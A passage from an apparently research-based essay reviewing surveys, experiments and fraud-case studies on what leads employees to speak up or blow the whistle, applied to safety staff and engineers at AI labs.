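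The perception of unfairness could also have resulted from reporting rather than prompted it. Three quarters of the external group had also reported internally, and if their managers ignored or punished them, they would have had good reason to call the organization unfair when they answered the Board's questionnaire. Dungan and colleagues' findings weaken one common accusation, that people who go outside have more selfish or antisocial motives. Neither their moral concerns nor the value they placed on bonuses and advancement distinguished them from colleagues who reported only internally.

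The evidence on reporting outside the organization therefore comes from a few hundred federal employees, 63 court cases and some small studies of intentions. None of it separates out the people who spoke to the press, let alone those who spoke under their own names. The surveys support roughly the following findings for each predictor.

| Predictor | Reporting at all, mostly internal | Going outside |
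|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | More reporting, with the most consistent support of any individual factor | No direct evidence on job duty; pressure from people close to the observer increases it |
| Rank | Slightly more reporting in US federal data, none detectable in Oelrich's companies; partly a matter of duty | No clear evidence |
| Tenure | Mixed; more reporting among veterans in some studies | More newcomers in dismissal cases, no link in other studies |
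| Job performance and pay | Usually higher among those who report | No clear evidence |
| Occupation | Some groups report less, for reasons that could include what they see | No clear evidence |
| Concern for others | More reporting, by a modest amount | Possibly more, but the data are too few to tell |
| Loyalty to the organization | Less reporting, though the effect is fragile | No detectable effect |
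| A fair employer with known channels | More reporting | Less, though people may call an employer unfair because of how it treated their first report |

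## Studies of who speaks up to superiors

Most employees' worries at work don't involve wrongdoing, and surveys of whistleblowers don't cover them. Research on employee voice is a much larger field that covers speaking up in general, from a suggestion about scheduling to a warning that a product is unsafe. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2023) reviews 158 papers published in leading journals between 2014 and 2021. It excludes external whistleblowing, so these studies describe how people behave before anyone outside the company hears of a problem.

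### Who rates the speaker

Employees mostly speak up in conversation, which leaves no record, so researchers usually ask the employee, a co-worker or the supervisor how often the employee does it. For *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), Detert and Burris asked 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in one restaurant chain about their general manager's behavior and how often they themselves spoke up. They also followed 223 shift managers for ten months and had the general managers rate how often the shift managers spoke up.

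Results can depend on who does the rating. An employee who likes her boss may describe both herself and him generously, which would make good bosses look better at encouraging voice than they are. A supervisor knows only about the remarks that reached him, and he may not remember them fairly. Morrison describes research in which supervisors gave higher-status employees more credit for speaking up even when lower-status employees did it more often.

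Whether senior or junior employees appear to speak up more can depend on who does the rating. Suppose a senior engineer raises four concerns in a month and a junior engineer raises six, but their manager remembers three from the senior engineer and two from the junior one. The manager's ratings will show that the senior engineer speaks up more, while the engineers' own counts will show the opposite. In *Voice Echoes*, a review of 163 articles on what happens after people speak up, Nieberle and Fladerer (2025) complain that researchers are often imprecise about who rates voice and who hears it.

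### Suggestions and warnings

Researchers increasingly distinguish two kinds of voice. *Promotive voice* is a suggestion for doing things better, such as an engineer's proposal for a faster way to run tests. *Prohibitive voice* is a warning about something that harms or could harm the organization, such as an engineer's report that the tests miss a dangerous failure. Most of what AI safety staff have to say to their superiors is presumably prohibitive.

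Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, found that people who make more suggestions tend to perform better at their jobs, while people who give more warnings tend to perform worse. In the early federal surveys, by contrast, whistleblowers were high performers, although all the data in those surveys was self-reported. Managers may give lower ratings to people who give warnings, and colleagues may stop cooperating with them, which would make their jobs harder.

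Giving warnings is also more draining than making suggestions. In studies that Nieberle and Fladerer review, people felt proud after making suggestions and anxious after giving warnings. One study found that giving a warning in a meeting brought immediate relief, but another found that people ended the day in a worse mood when they had given one. Making suggestions tends to lead people to speak up more later, while giving warnings depletes them and tends to lead them to speak up less. An employee who keeps raising risks may therefore stop even if nobody punishes her.

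Chamberlin and colleagues also sorted the predictors of overall voice into five groups and identified the strongest in each: personal initiative, a feeling of responsibility, engagement with the work, a good relationship with the boss, and a positive workplace climate. Neither rank nor tenure is among the five. The finding on responsibility fits the whistleblowing surveys, where a duty to report was the best-supported individual predictor, although reports that a job requires don't count as voice.

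More than a third of the predictors related differently to suggestions than to warnings. These included a sense of responsibility, commitment to the organization, detachment from it, leaders' openness and *psychological safety* (the belief that speaking up won't bring punishment or ridicule). Morrison (2014), an earlier review also called *Employee Voice and Silence*, noted that psychological safety is more closely tied to warnings than to suggestions. A factor that predicts suggestions may therefore not predict warnings, even within one company.

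The research closest to AI safety concerns is on *safety voice*, which means speaking up about hazards at work. Noort, Reader and Gillespie, in *Speaking Up to Prevent Harm*, consider it closer to prohibitive than to promotive voice because it responds to a hazard. *See something, say something*, by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, combined 49 studies covering a total of 50,856 participants and found that safety voice was more common where the work environment, the leaders and workers at all levels supported safety. However, a worker who reports loose scaffolding is often protecting himself and the people next to him, whereas most of the people AI researchers say they worry about are outside the lab.

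### Rank and the openness of leaders

Feeling powerless may explain much of what looks like an effect of rank. *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*, by Morrison and See, describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys they ran with Caitlin Pan. People who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold concerns. According to IEDP's *Why Don't Employees Speak-Up?*, which covers the same research, the effect was much smaller when employees saw their supervisor as open to input. A junior employee with an open boss may therefore speak about as freely as a senior one.

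Having an open supervisor isn't always enough to get employees to speak up. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) draws on 89 interviews at a high-tech multinational. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses. An engineer who trusts her team lead may still keep quiet because of something a vice president once said to someone else.

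Risk and futility also seem to have different effects. Morrison highlights a meta-analysis and six-month panel study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, who found that voice and silence aren't simply opposites. Voice depended most on whether people thought they had an impact, and silence depended most on whether they felt safe. The same person can do both, as when an engineer speaks up more than anyone else on her team but holds back the one concern she is afraid to raise.

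The finding suggests that, in the earlier inequality $pB > qC$, raising $p$, the chance of success, mainly leads people to say more, while lowering $q$, the chance of retaliation, mainly leads them to hide less. A lab that only promised not to punish anyone might hear fewer new concerns than it expected.

### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees about concerns they had not raised with a superior. Thirty-four (85 percent) had felt unable to raise an issue they considered important, and only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Employees most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned, while 20 percent mentioned ethics or fairness.

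The table shows the fears and beliefs they gave as reasons. The last column is an inference about what happens to each one when the employee resigns.

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees | After resigning |
|---|---|---|
| Being seen as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% | Weaker, unless the reputation reaches the next employer |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% | Weaker for working relationships, but not for friendships |
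| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% | Weaker if a new audience might act |
| Losing the job or a promotion | 22.5% | Gone, though other penalties can remain |
| Harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% | Unchanged, or stronger if the criticism is public |

About a third also mentioned their own lack of experience, tenure or rank. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who were fairly young and had been in their current jobs for an average of four years, so the study may exaggerate how much inexperience matters in a whole workforce.

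Interviewees feared a bad reputation mainly because they expected colleagues to trust a "troublemaker" less, leave him out of discussions and stop cooperating, until he could no longer do his job well. One man in financial services felt "a moral imperative to act" when his firm was easing out a co-worker, but he thought that speaking up could get him fired or put him out of favor, and he did nothing.

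Some interviewees had learned to keep quiet from their own experience, such as receiving unkind emails after suggesting an idea at a meeting. Others had learned from what happened to colleagues. Detert and Amy Edmondson have called such beliefs *implicit voice theories*, taken-for-granted rules of self-censorship. Employees may keep following these rules after the manager who taught them has left. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that others knew of the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it, so a concern can be widely known among staff without reaching senior managers.

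### Employees who plan to leave

Burris, Detert and Chiaburu (2008), in *Quitting before leaving*, asked 499 managers in the restaurant industry whether they intended to leave their company and how emotionally committed they were to it. Managers who intended to leave spoke up less, which helped to explain why those with abusive or distant bosses spoke up less. Emotional commitment made no difference. Loyalty may matter less to speaking up than whether people still expect to be there when things improve. The cause could also run the other way, if people start looking for another job because they can't get a hearing.

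UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Employees ready to quit might behave badly before heading out the door* describes findings that people thinking of leaving help less and slack off more, especially when their reasons for leaving are within the firm's control. Someone leaving in disgust at company policy might therefore be among the least likely to keep arguing about it in meetings.

This finding is compatible with the public resignation letters from AI labs, because the restaurant study describes the typical employee who is thinking of leaving, and people who publish such letters are very unusual. Suppose that 200 people leave a lab in a year and four of them publish warnings. Outsiders would hear from those four, but a survey of everyone who left would find that 98 percent said nothing in public.

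An employee can also give up on improving a company and still worry about the danger she thinks it poses. A restaurant manager mostly leaves the problem behind when he changes jobs. A researcher who thinks her lab is building something dangerous to everyone will still have that worry after she resigns, but resigning frees her from several of the fears in the table. She may have argued internally for a year, given up, planned her departure in silence and then published a letter. A survey taken in her last months at the lab would record her as a disengaged employee who rarely spoke up.

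### From voice to public dissent

Employees speak up often enough for researchers to compare the same person on different days, and managers frequently welcome it. But even welcome ideas can cause problems for the person who suggests them. Nieberle and Fladerer cite a 2024 study in which managers gave the extra work to the person who had made the suggestion, who then regretted speaking up. They cite another in which people whose ideas won the manager's support felt that co-workers envied them. Both penalties are mild compared with dismissal or a lawsuit.

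The standard questionnaires are also a poor guide to serious cases. Morrison considers *ethical voice*, speaking up about moral wrongs at work, the field's most significant gap, because the usual scales don't cover misconduct, harassment or fraud. Chen and Treviño observe that people generally treat whistleblowing as a last resort, so several predictors of voice could have the opposite relationship with public dissent. The last column of this table is again inference.

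| Predictor | Voice to superiors | Public dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Personal initiative | More | Probably more |
| Felt responsibility | More | More if the person feels responsible to the public, less if to the company |
| Open leaders and a good relationship with the boss | More, though very close relationships can suppress it | Probably less, because fewer concerns remain unresolved |
| Intention to leave | Less | Probably more, among people who still care about the issue |
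| Belief that superiors won't act | Less | More if the public or a regulator might act |
| Feeling powerless at work | Less | Unclear: less credibility, but fewer alternatives |

It is plausible, but not certain, that open leaders hear more concerns internally and face less public dissent. In a hypothetical example, two labs each have 100 employees with a serious concern. At the open lab, 80 of them raise it and management satisfies 60, which leaves 40 dissatisfied. At the closed lab, 40 raise it and management satisfies 10, which leaves 90 dissatisfied. If 5 percent of the dissatisfied employees at each lab go public, the open lab has 2 public critics on average and the closed lab has 4.5, even though twice as many employees spoke up internally at the open lab.

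But employees at the open lab may also feel safer criticizing it in public, as Hubinger and Marks did while still working at Anthropic. If more than about 11 percent of the open lab's 40 dissatisfied employees went public, it would have more public critics than the closed lab. A lab could therefore have many public critics because it ignores its staff or because it tolerates dissent.

Felt responsibility matters most for comparing safety staff with engineers. In voice research, it usually means feeling responsible for improving one's own workplace, which an infrastructure engineer can feel as strongly as anyone. Public dissent over AI risk calls for a sense of responsibility to people outside the company. An engineer who persistently raises a flaw in the training cluster may still think that protecting those people is someone else's job.

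## Experiments and hypothetical scenarios

In real workplaces, people with different jobs also tend to differ in their values and finances. If safety researchers at an AI lab speak out more than engineers, their job, values or finances could be the reason, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

Experimenters can separate the effects of duty and money from those of values and courage by *random assignment*, which means using chance to decide which participants have a duty to report, or which will lose money by reporting. With enough participants, the groups will have much the same values and courage, so a clear difference in reporting must come from the duty or the money. But researchers can't put real careers at risk, so their participants imagine a wrong or encounter a small one in a laboratory.

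### An unethical request in Amsterdam

In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) tested 149 students one at a time at the VU University in Amsterdam. A stern, formally dressed experimenter first asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome in which six people had spent time completely isolated, unable to see or hear anything. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on to protect their data.

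The experimenter wanted to repeat the isolation study on students, and he asked the participant to write a message persuading the people they had just named to sign up. The message had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and not mention the harmful effects. He left the participant alone for three minutes to think, and then for seven minutes in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and some forms from the university's research committee. Anyone who thought the study was unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously.

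A separate group of 138 students read a description of the set-up and predicted what they and the average student would do.

| | What students did | What others said they would do | What others expected of the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message, no report | 76.5% (114) | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused, no report | 14.1% (21) | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported to the committee | 9.4% (14) | 64.5% | 37.3% |

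Nine of the 14 students who reported had also written the message, so only five both refused and reported. With numbers this small, the true reporting rate among students like those in the study could be anywhere from about 6 to 15 percent.

This study had only one condition, so it had no random assignment. Its advantage over a survey is that everyone saw the same wrongdoing, with the same evidence and the same place to report it, so differences in exposure can't explain who reported. Fear of losing a job can't explain why students stayed silent, since the form was anonymous and they could leave at any time without penalty.

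To find what set the reporters apart, Bocchiaro and colleagues measured six broad personality traits, including honesty, and whether each student tended to favor joint gains or their own. Neither these measures nor gender distinguished the three groups. Reporters showed a slight tendency toward more religious faith. The researchers warned that their sample was too small for firm conclusions. Indeed, if the 14 reporters had differed from the 114 students who complied by half a standard deviation on some trait, a study of this size would have had only about a 40 percent chance of detecting it.

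A later and larger project, *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017), did find a difference. It ran six conditions with 600 students, and those low in right-wing authoritarianism, a disposition to submit to authority and convention, were the most likely to disobey. That result concerns refusing rather than reporting.

The 21 students who refused without reporting resemble employees who quit over a matter of conscience and tell nobody. Most had decided in the first room, and afterwards avoided conversation and eye contact with the experimenter. Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest the students may not have realized they could do anything more.

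### Whether intentions predict action

Students in Amsterdam were about seven times as likely to say they would report as to actually do so. This is a problem for the field because much of its evidence comes from people describing what they would do. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of whistleblowing intentions. Participants responded to a hypothetical scenario in 117 of them, and only 30 dealt with past events.

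Oelrich compared intention and action within a single survey. He asked employees who had suspected serious fraud whether they had reported it, and asked the others what they would do in a similar case. About 42 percent of the 233 in the first group had reported. The others averaged 3.35 on a five-point scale, or about 59 percent if the scale is read, generously, as a probability. The gap is far narrower than in the Amsterdam study, perhaps because employees can imagine fraud at their own firm more easily than students can imagine a strange request in a laboratory.

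Oelrich concluded that the same factors affect real and hypothetical decisions, but that people underestimate how strongly some of them will affect a real one. In his main model, fear of retaliation had four times as large an effect on real decisions as on hypothetical ones, and compliance measures had twice the effect.

Some of this comes from how he scored the answers. He coded real decisions as 1 or 5, the ends of the scale, while the hypothetical answers clustered nearer the middle. The scores for real decisions therefore varied more, which makes any predictor's effect on them look larger. When each effect is divided by the spread of the answers, fear still matters a little more than twice as much in real decisions as in hypothetical ones, but the difference for compliance measures nearly disappears. His other models, which treat the answers as yes or no, also show little difference for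 compliance measures, but their results for fear are mixed.

The two groups were also different people at different companies, and employees at a firm where fraud happens may have better reasons to be afraid. The 2005 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had the opposite result, with predictors more strongly related to intentions than to actions. Scenarios seem reasonably good for identifying which factors matter but poor for estimating how much they matter or how many people will act.

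### Fairness against loyalty

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tried to change people's values briefly to see whether their willingness to report offenses would change too. They recruited 142 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned them to write three short essays on either why justice matters more than loyalty or the reverse. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, if the culprit were a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend or a family member.

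On a seven-point scale, the fairness writers averaged 4.98 and the loyalty writers 4.47. The difference is 0.47 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen fairness writer would be more willing to report than a randomly chosen loyalty writer about 63 percent of the time.

Some participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people and presented the essays and the questions as two unrelated studies, the difference shrank to 0.36 standard deviations. Neither version had a group that wrote about something neutral, so it's unclear whether the fairness essays made people more willing or the loyalty essays made them less willing.

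The effect depended on who the culprit was. In the first version, the essays shifted willingness to report a family member by almost a point but made no detectable difference for a stranger. This is presumably because fairness and loyalty conflict only when people feel loyal to the culprit.

In the last study by Waytz and colleagues, participants' reports seemed to have consequences. After writing about either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, 157 people did a dull typing task and saw sloppy work that a previous worker had supposedly submitted. The researchers asked them whether that worker had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. Those who had written about fairness judged the worker more harshly, by 0.37 standard deviations. Their answers are closer to real behavior than responses to a hypothetical scenario, but the participants risked nothing, and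 they were reporting an anonymous stranger who had no power over them. In a newspaper article, Waytz and colleagues acknowledged that a five-minute writing task won't make government contractors leak secrets.

They also point out that people can be loyal to groups of different sizes. An employee may see a report as betraying the team and also as serving the company or society. An AI researcher who thinks she owes her loyalty to humanity, or to her lab's founding mission, may feel little conflict between the two values.

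### Friends, peers and bosses

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found, to their surprise, that people who were closer to the wrongdoer were more willing to report. The results of Waytz and colleagues suggest the opposite. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) explains the conflict by separating psychological closeness from hierarchical closeness. It combines 22 experiments with a total of 4,316 participants, all of which measured intentions.

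Personal closeness, such as friendship, lowered willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations. Closeness in rank raised it by 0.34, because people were more willing to report a peer than a superior. A study that combines the two kinds of closeness could therefore find a positive effect, a negative effect or none. In real offices the two effects also tend to cancel out, since people mostly make friends with colleagues of their own rank.

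Batolas and colleagues list several experiments with working professionals. In a Chinese study, software engineers knew that a project was failing and that their team leader wanted them to hide this from senior management. Personal closeness lowered their willingness to report by 0.61 standard deviations. In two studies of auditors and two of nurses, it did so by only 0.14 to 0.29. These results only hint that professions with strong reporting norms are less swayed by friendship than engineers are, because the studies differ in country and scenario, and closeness also mattered a great deal to US and Philippine military cadets asked about reporting breaches of their ethics code.

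If the hint is right, it could help explain the gap between safety staff and engineers at AI labs. A safety researcher often examines what other teams have built, while an engineer who reports a problem with her own team's system is reporting colleagues she knows well. However, nearly all of these experiments involve an identifiable culprit. Many public warnings from AI researchers are about a company's strategy or a whole industry, so they implicate fewer of the researcher's friends.

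### Making reporting a duty

The evidence that a duty to report increases reporting is weaker in experiments than in the surveys. Treviño and Victor (1992), in *Peer Reporting of Unethical Behavior*, ran two scenario studies of reporting a fellow group member. They predicted that people would be more inclined to report, and would think better of someone who did, if the group had defined reporting as a responsibility of its members or if the misconduct hurt the group. The results gave these predictions mixed support and differed between the two settings.

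In both studies, participants who thought a peer reporter was highly ethical also found the reporter unlikable. Even when employees have a duty to report, their colleagues may dislike them for doing it.

Victor, Trevino and Shapiro (1993), in *Peer reporting of unethical behavior*, followed this up with a field survey about theft in a fast-food restaurant. A survey can cover actual reports as well as inclinations, but it lacks random assignment, and employees who already approve of reporting may be more likely to call it part of their job. As recently as 2017, little was known about whether formal rules requiring employees to report each other increase reporting, according to *On the effectiveness of peer reporting policies*.

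The mixed results do not show how much of the link in the surveys comes from the duty itself and how much from the kind of people who take such jobs. Randomly assigning participants an imaginary duty removes that self-selection, but it also removes the training, contacts and professional pride that make a real duty feel binding.

Bosses and colleagues also affect whether employees report misconduct. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) used two field studies and a laboratory study to test whether employees report it internally more often when their supervisors and co-workers behave ethically. In the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, Mayer says the findings contradict the conventional wisdom that personal characteristics drive the decision to speak up. That goes too far, because personal characteristics could matter as well as surroundings.

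### Real money and public approval

Economists tie participants' pay to their choices, so that reporting costs them money. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, built a miniature firm in the laboratory. A manager could break the law to earn money for himself and his employees at the expense of other participants, who played members of the public. An employee who had gained from this could blow the whistle, and the manager was then automatically fined.

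The researchers varied three things. Whistleblowers either lost money overall or received a reward that left them better off. In some sessions, members of the public could send them a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money.

In an experiment by Butler and colleagues, rewards made whistleblowing more common. The chance of being judged by the public made it more common when the public knew about the harm and less common when it didn't, which suggests that people expect approval only from a public that understands the harm. The public sent more approval to whistleblowers who received a reward, although the researchers had wondered whether a reward would make them look greedy. Only left-leaning participants responded to public judgment, and this pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment at a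 university with a mostly right-leaning student body.

The paper illustrates the visibility of harm with two leakers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about a war with obvious casualties, is widely considered a hero. Edward Snowden revealed a more diffuse harm, and opinion about him is divided. A warning about a future AI catastrophe is closer to Snowden's case, unless the audience already believes in the danger. An engineer who expects the public to ignore or ridicule the warning has one more reason to keep quiet.

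Butler and colleagues also describe related experiments. Carpenter and colleagues found that sharing profits can encourage workers to report colleagues who shirk. But shirking costs the firm money. When wrongdoing makes the firm money, profit-sharing probably discourages reporting, because the reporter would lose a share of the gains. Schmolke and Utikal found that even modest rewards increased reporting.

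In an experiment by Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr, as in the miniature firm, the employee benefited from the manager's wrongdoing, a third party lost out, and blowing the whistle was costly. Employees who were more altruistic and more concerned about ethical issues were more likely to report the wrongdoing. This conflicts with the null result from Amsterdam, although that study had only 14 reporters. Altruism and ethical concern also relate more directly to the decision to report than a broad trait such as extraversion does. But the researchers could only measure these traits, not assign them, so something else about these employees could explain the difference.

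### What small stakes can show

Students in laboratory experiments risk a few euros rather than a career, but the low stakes make some results more informative. More than three quarters of the Amsterdam students went along with a request to deceive their own friends, even though they had almost nothing to lose by refusing. Deference and a feeling that someone else is responsible can evidently keep people quiet without any threat. Students who complied said things like "It was expected of me", while those who defied the experimenter described themselves as responsible for what happened.

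Small stakes probably exaggerate the influence of values. Suppose participants' personal losses from reporting are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units, and an essay on fairness makes reporting worth 2 units more to them. About 20 percent of them will report because of the essay. If the losses ranged from 0 to 100, as they might for someone facing dismissal and a lawsuit, the same 2 units would lead about 2 percent to report. But real wrongs may stir much stronger feelings than an essay does, so conviction could have more or less influence in a real case than in the laboratory.

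The experiments also reveal little about moral conviction in Skitka's sense. An essay can bring a general value to mind for a few minutes, but experimenters can't assign people to the state of a researcher who has believed for ten years that advanced AI could kill everyone. Nicholls and colleagues list moral conviction among the traits linked to whistleblowing, but they cite only one study, which measured intentions.

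People's own accounts can't settle whether conviction led them to report or is how they justified reporting afterwards. In another of their studies, Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned 135 people to recall either a time when they had reported someone's wrongdoing or a time when they had chosen not to. Those who recalled reporting rated fairness as a stronger influence on their decision than loyalty (8.0 out of 10 against 4.7), while those who recalled not reporting rated loyalty higher (7.6 against 4.5). Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have held similar values. The difference must come either from the incidents, with fairness mattering more in those people reported and loyalty in those they didn't, or from people citing whichever value makes their decision look good.

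The essay experiments are better evidence that values can be a cause, because participants wrote the essays before giving their answers. The online study by Dungan, Young and Waytz supports the same conclusion. Together, these studies make it likely that moral concern has a modest effect on whether some people report. They are much weaker evidence that any particular whistleblower's explanation is correct. A departing AI researcher who writes that conscience left her no choice may be right, but a colleague who shares her convictions and stayed silent could probably give a sincere moral reason too.

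## Fraud cases, money and outside options

In most surveys and experiments, researchers ask people whether they have reported wrongdoing or would report it. Archival researchers start instead with a recorded fraud or complaint, then find out who revealed it and what they lost by doing so. This lets them study real disclosures, usually made to someone outside the company, by people whose careers were at risk.

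This method's main weakness is that it covers only the frauds that came to light. The records also leave out most of the employees who knew about a fraud and said nothing. If 50 employees know about a fraud and one reports it, the case is recorded as revealed by an employee, and the other 49 don't appear.

### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions, because law firms sue so routinely after a share price falls that few important frauds would escape a suit. They kept domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 suits. Then they removed suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, along with some that didn't concern fraud by the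 company's own management. Almost all the remaining companies settled without admitting anything, so the frauds are, strictly speaking, allegations.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the scandal. It often wasn't the person the public remembers. Sherron Watkins became famous as the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with setting off that scandal.

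In 64 of the cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. The table shows who revealed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
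| Media | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms | 17 | 11% | 8% |

Employees were the largest group, but they revealed only 12 percent of all 216 frauds. Yet the researchers think few frauds could happen without several employees knowing. Employees' true share may be higher, because they could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and regulators.

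Auditors have a professional duty to examine the accounts, yet they revealed only 11 percent of the cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 and a new auditing standard later that year gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Their share then rose from 6 percent (7 of 114 cases) to 24 percent (9 of 38). The act also strengthened protection for employees who report fraud, but the share of cases revealed by employees fell from 18 to 13 percent. Employees revealed only five cases after the act, which is too few to show that protection doesn't work. Many rules changed at once, so the increase among auditors can't be credited to their new duty alone, but it does fit the survey evidence on job duty.

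*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, a copy of the same study, lists job titles for 13 of the named employee whistleblowers. Eight were executives or senior finance staff, including a chief executive and two chief financial officers. The others were two managers, a management trainee and two engineers, one of whom came across misconduct at a power company while trying to maintain safety standards. Senior people make up a much larger share of this group than of any normal workforce, but they are also the people who see the accounts.

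Only two of the ten entries for anonymous whistleblowers mention executives. The rest include accounting staff, unionized maintenance workers, a group of doctors and a union. A list of named whistleblowers may therefore exaggerate how senior whistleblowers are, because junior employees more often speak anonymously or as a group, but ten cases are only weak evidence for this.

### What happened to the employees

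Dyck and colleagues looked closely at 27 employee cases, one more than in their main count. In 10, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 14 of the other 17 (82 percent), the whistleblowers said they lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities sharply changed because of what they revealed. A lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer who blew the whistle at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

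Some had strong reasons to speak anyway. In about a third of the named cases, the employee may have wanted to avoid legal liability for the fraud. This didn't always work, and Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Others may have wanted revenge, and several sued for wrongful dismissal. It isn't clear whether their employers fired them for complaining internally or they went public because they had already lost their jobs.

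A larger study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), found milder consequences. It used lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets private individuals sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. In their lawsuits, more than a third of employee whistleblowers said the company had fired them, about 16 percent reported harassment, and only 21 percent described no retaliation. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, but the overall rate of retaliation is close to that in the smaller study.

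Dey and colleagues then found career histories for 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, the whistleblowers took about a year to find a new job. For 52 percent, the new job was as good as the old one or better, and for 10 percent it was worse. Another 21 percent became self-employed. About a third changed industry, and that share rose to 42 percent by their most recent job, on average eight years after the lawsuit. These figures could be too optimistic, because people whose careers never recovered may be less likely to keep a public profile.

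The researchers also used public records to compare whistleblowers with colleagues of the same gender and a similar age who had held similar positions at the same firm. One, five and ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, a difference of $5,500 to $6,500. The income gap was mainly among rank-and-file employees. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in divorces or legal trouble. The income figures are medians for each person's neighborhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would seem to have lost nothing.

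Dey and colleagues compare this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000. Ignoring interest, a loss of $6,500 a year would use up the reward in about 21 years. On these averages, a whistleblower close to retirement would gain money overall, while a 30-year-old whose income never recovered would lose money. Someone who speaks out where the law offers no reward bears the whole loss.

The two studies probably differ because they cover different people. The 17 named employees revealed frauds at large companies that became national news. Many of the False Claims Act whistleblowers filed lawsuits that few people outside their companies heard about. An employee who publishes a warning about a famous company under her own name is in some ways closer to the first group.

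### Paying for information

Successful whistleblowers under the False Claims Act receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. These rewards matter most in industries that sell to the government, such as health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 7 of 17 health care frauds (41 percent) but only 19 of 135 in other industries (14 percent). Successful whistleblowers in their sample received an average of $46.7 million, but that figure comes from three awards, and the researchers list the same man for two of them.

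Seventeen cases is a small sample, so the true share in health care could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 67 percent. Dyck and colleagues checked two explanations for the gap other than money. One was that employees in regulated industries generally report more, and the other was that health care companies have flatter hierarchies, which would let more employees see what executives are doing. Neither explained the gap. But nurses and doctors have professional duties to patients that bank clerks and airline staff don't, and a comparison between industries can't easily separate the effect of those duties from the effect of the reward.

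Dey and colleagues had a better test because rewards changed within the same industries. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and an appeals-court ruling binds only the districts in its circuit. Three such rulings, at different times, increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain. The researchers compared the change in lawsuits in the affected districts with the change elsewhere over the same period. Potential whistleblowers couldn't control when the rulings came, and each appeal went to three randomly selected judges, so the change in rewards was close to a natural experiment.

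The affected districts received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average case after the rulings, and a somewhat larger share of cases ended in a settlement. The share of whistleblowers who had first reported internally didn't fall. These findings don't fit critics' expectation that rewards attract baseless claims and lead people to skip internal channels.

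This is good evidence that money causes some people to report, as it did in the laboratory. The effect looks much smaller than the gap between health care and other industries, but the two aren't directly comparable. The rulings made an existing reward somewhat larger, while the gap is between health care, where the reward is common, and industries where it is rare.

Ted Beatty's case shows how hard it is for a whistleblower to earn anything without a formal reward program. According to Dyck and colleagues, this former trainee at the energy company Dynegy tried to bet against its shares until he realized this would violate insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to a short seller, a newspaper and the government, but none of them gave him what he wanted. He got only a small consulting contract from a lawyer. He couldn't find another job, and he said someone had broken into his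 home.

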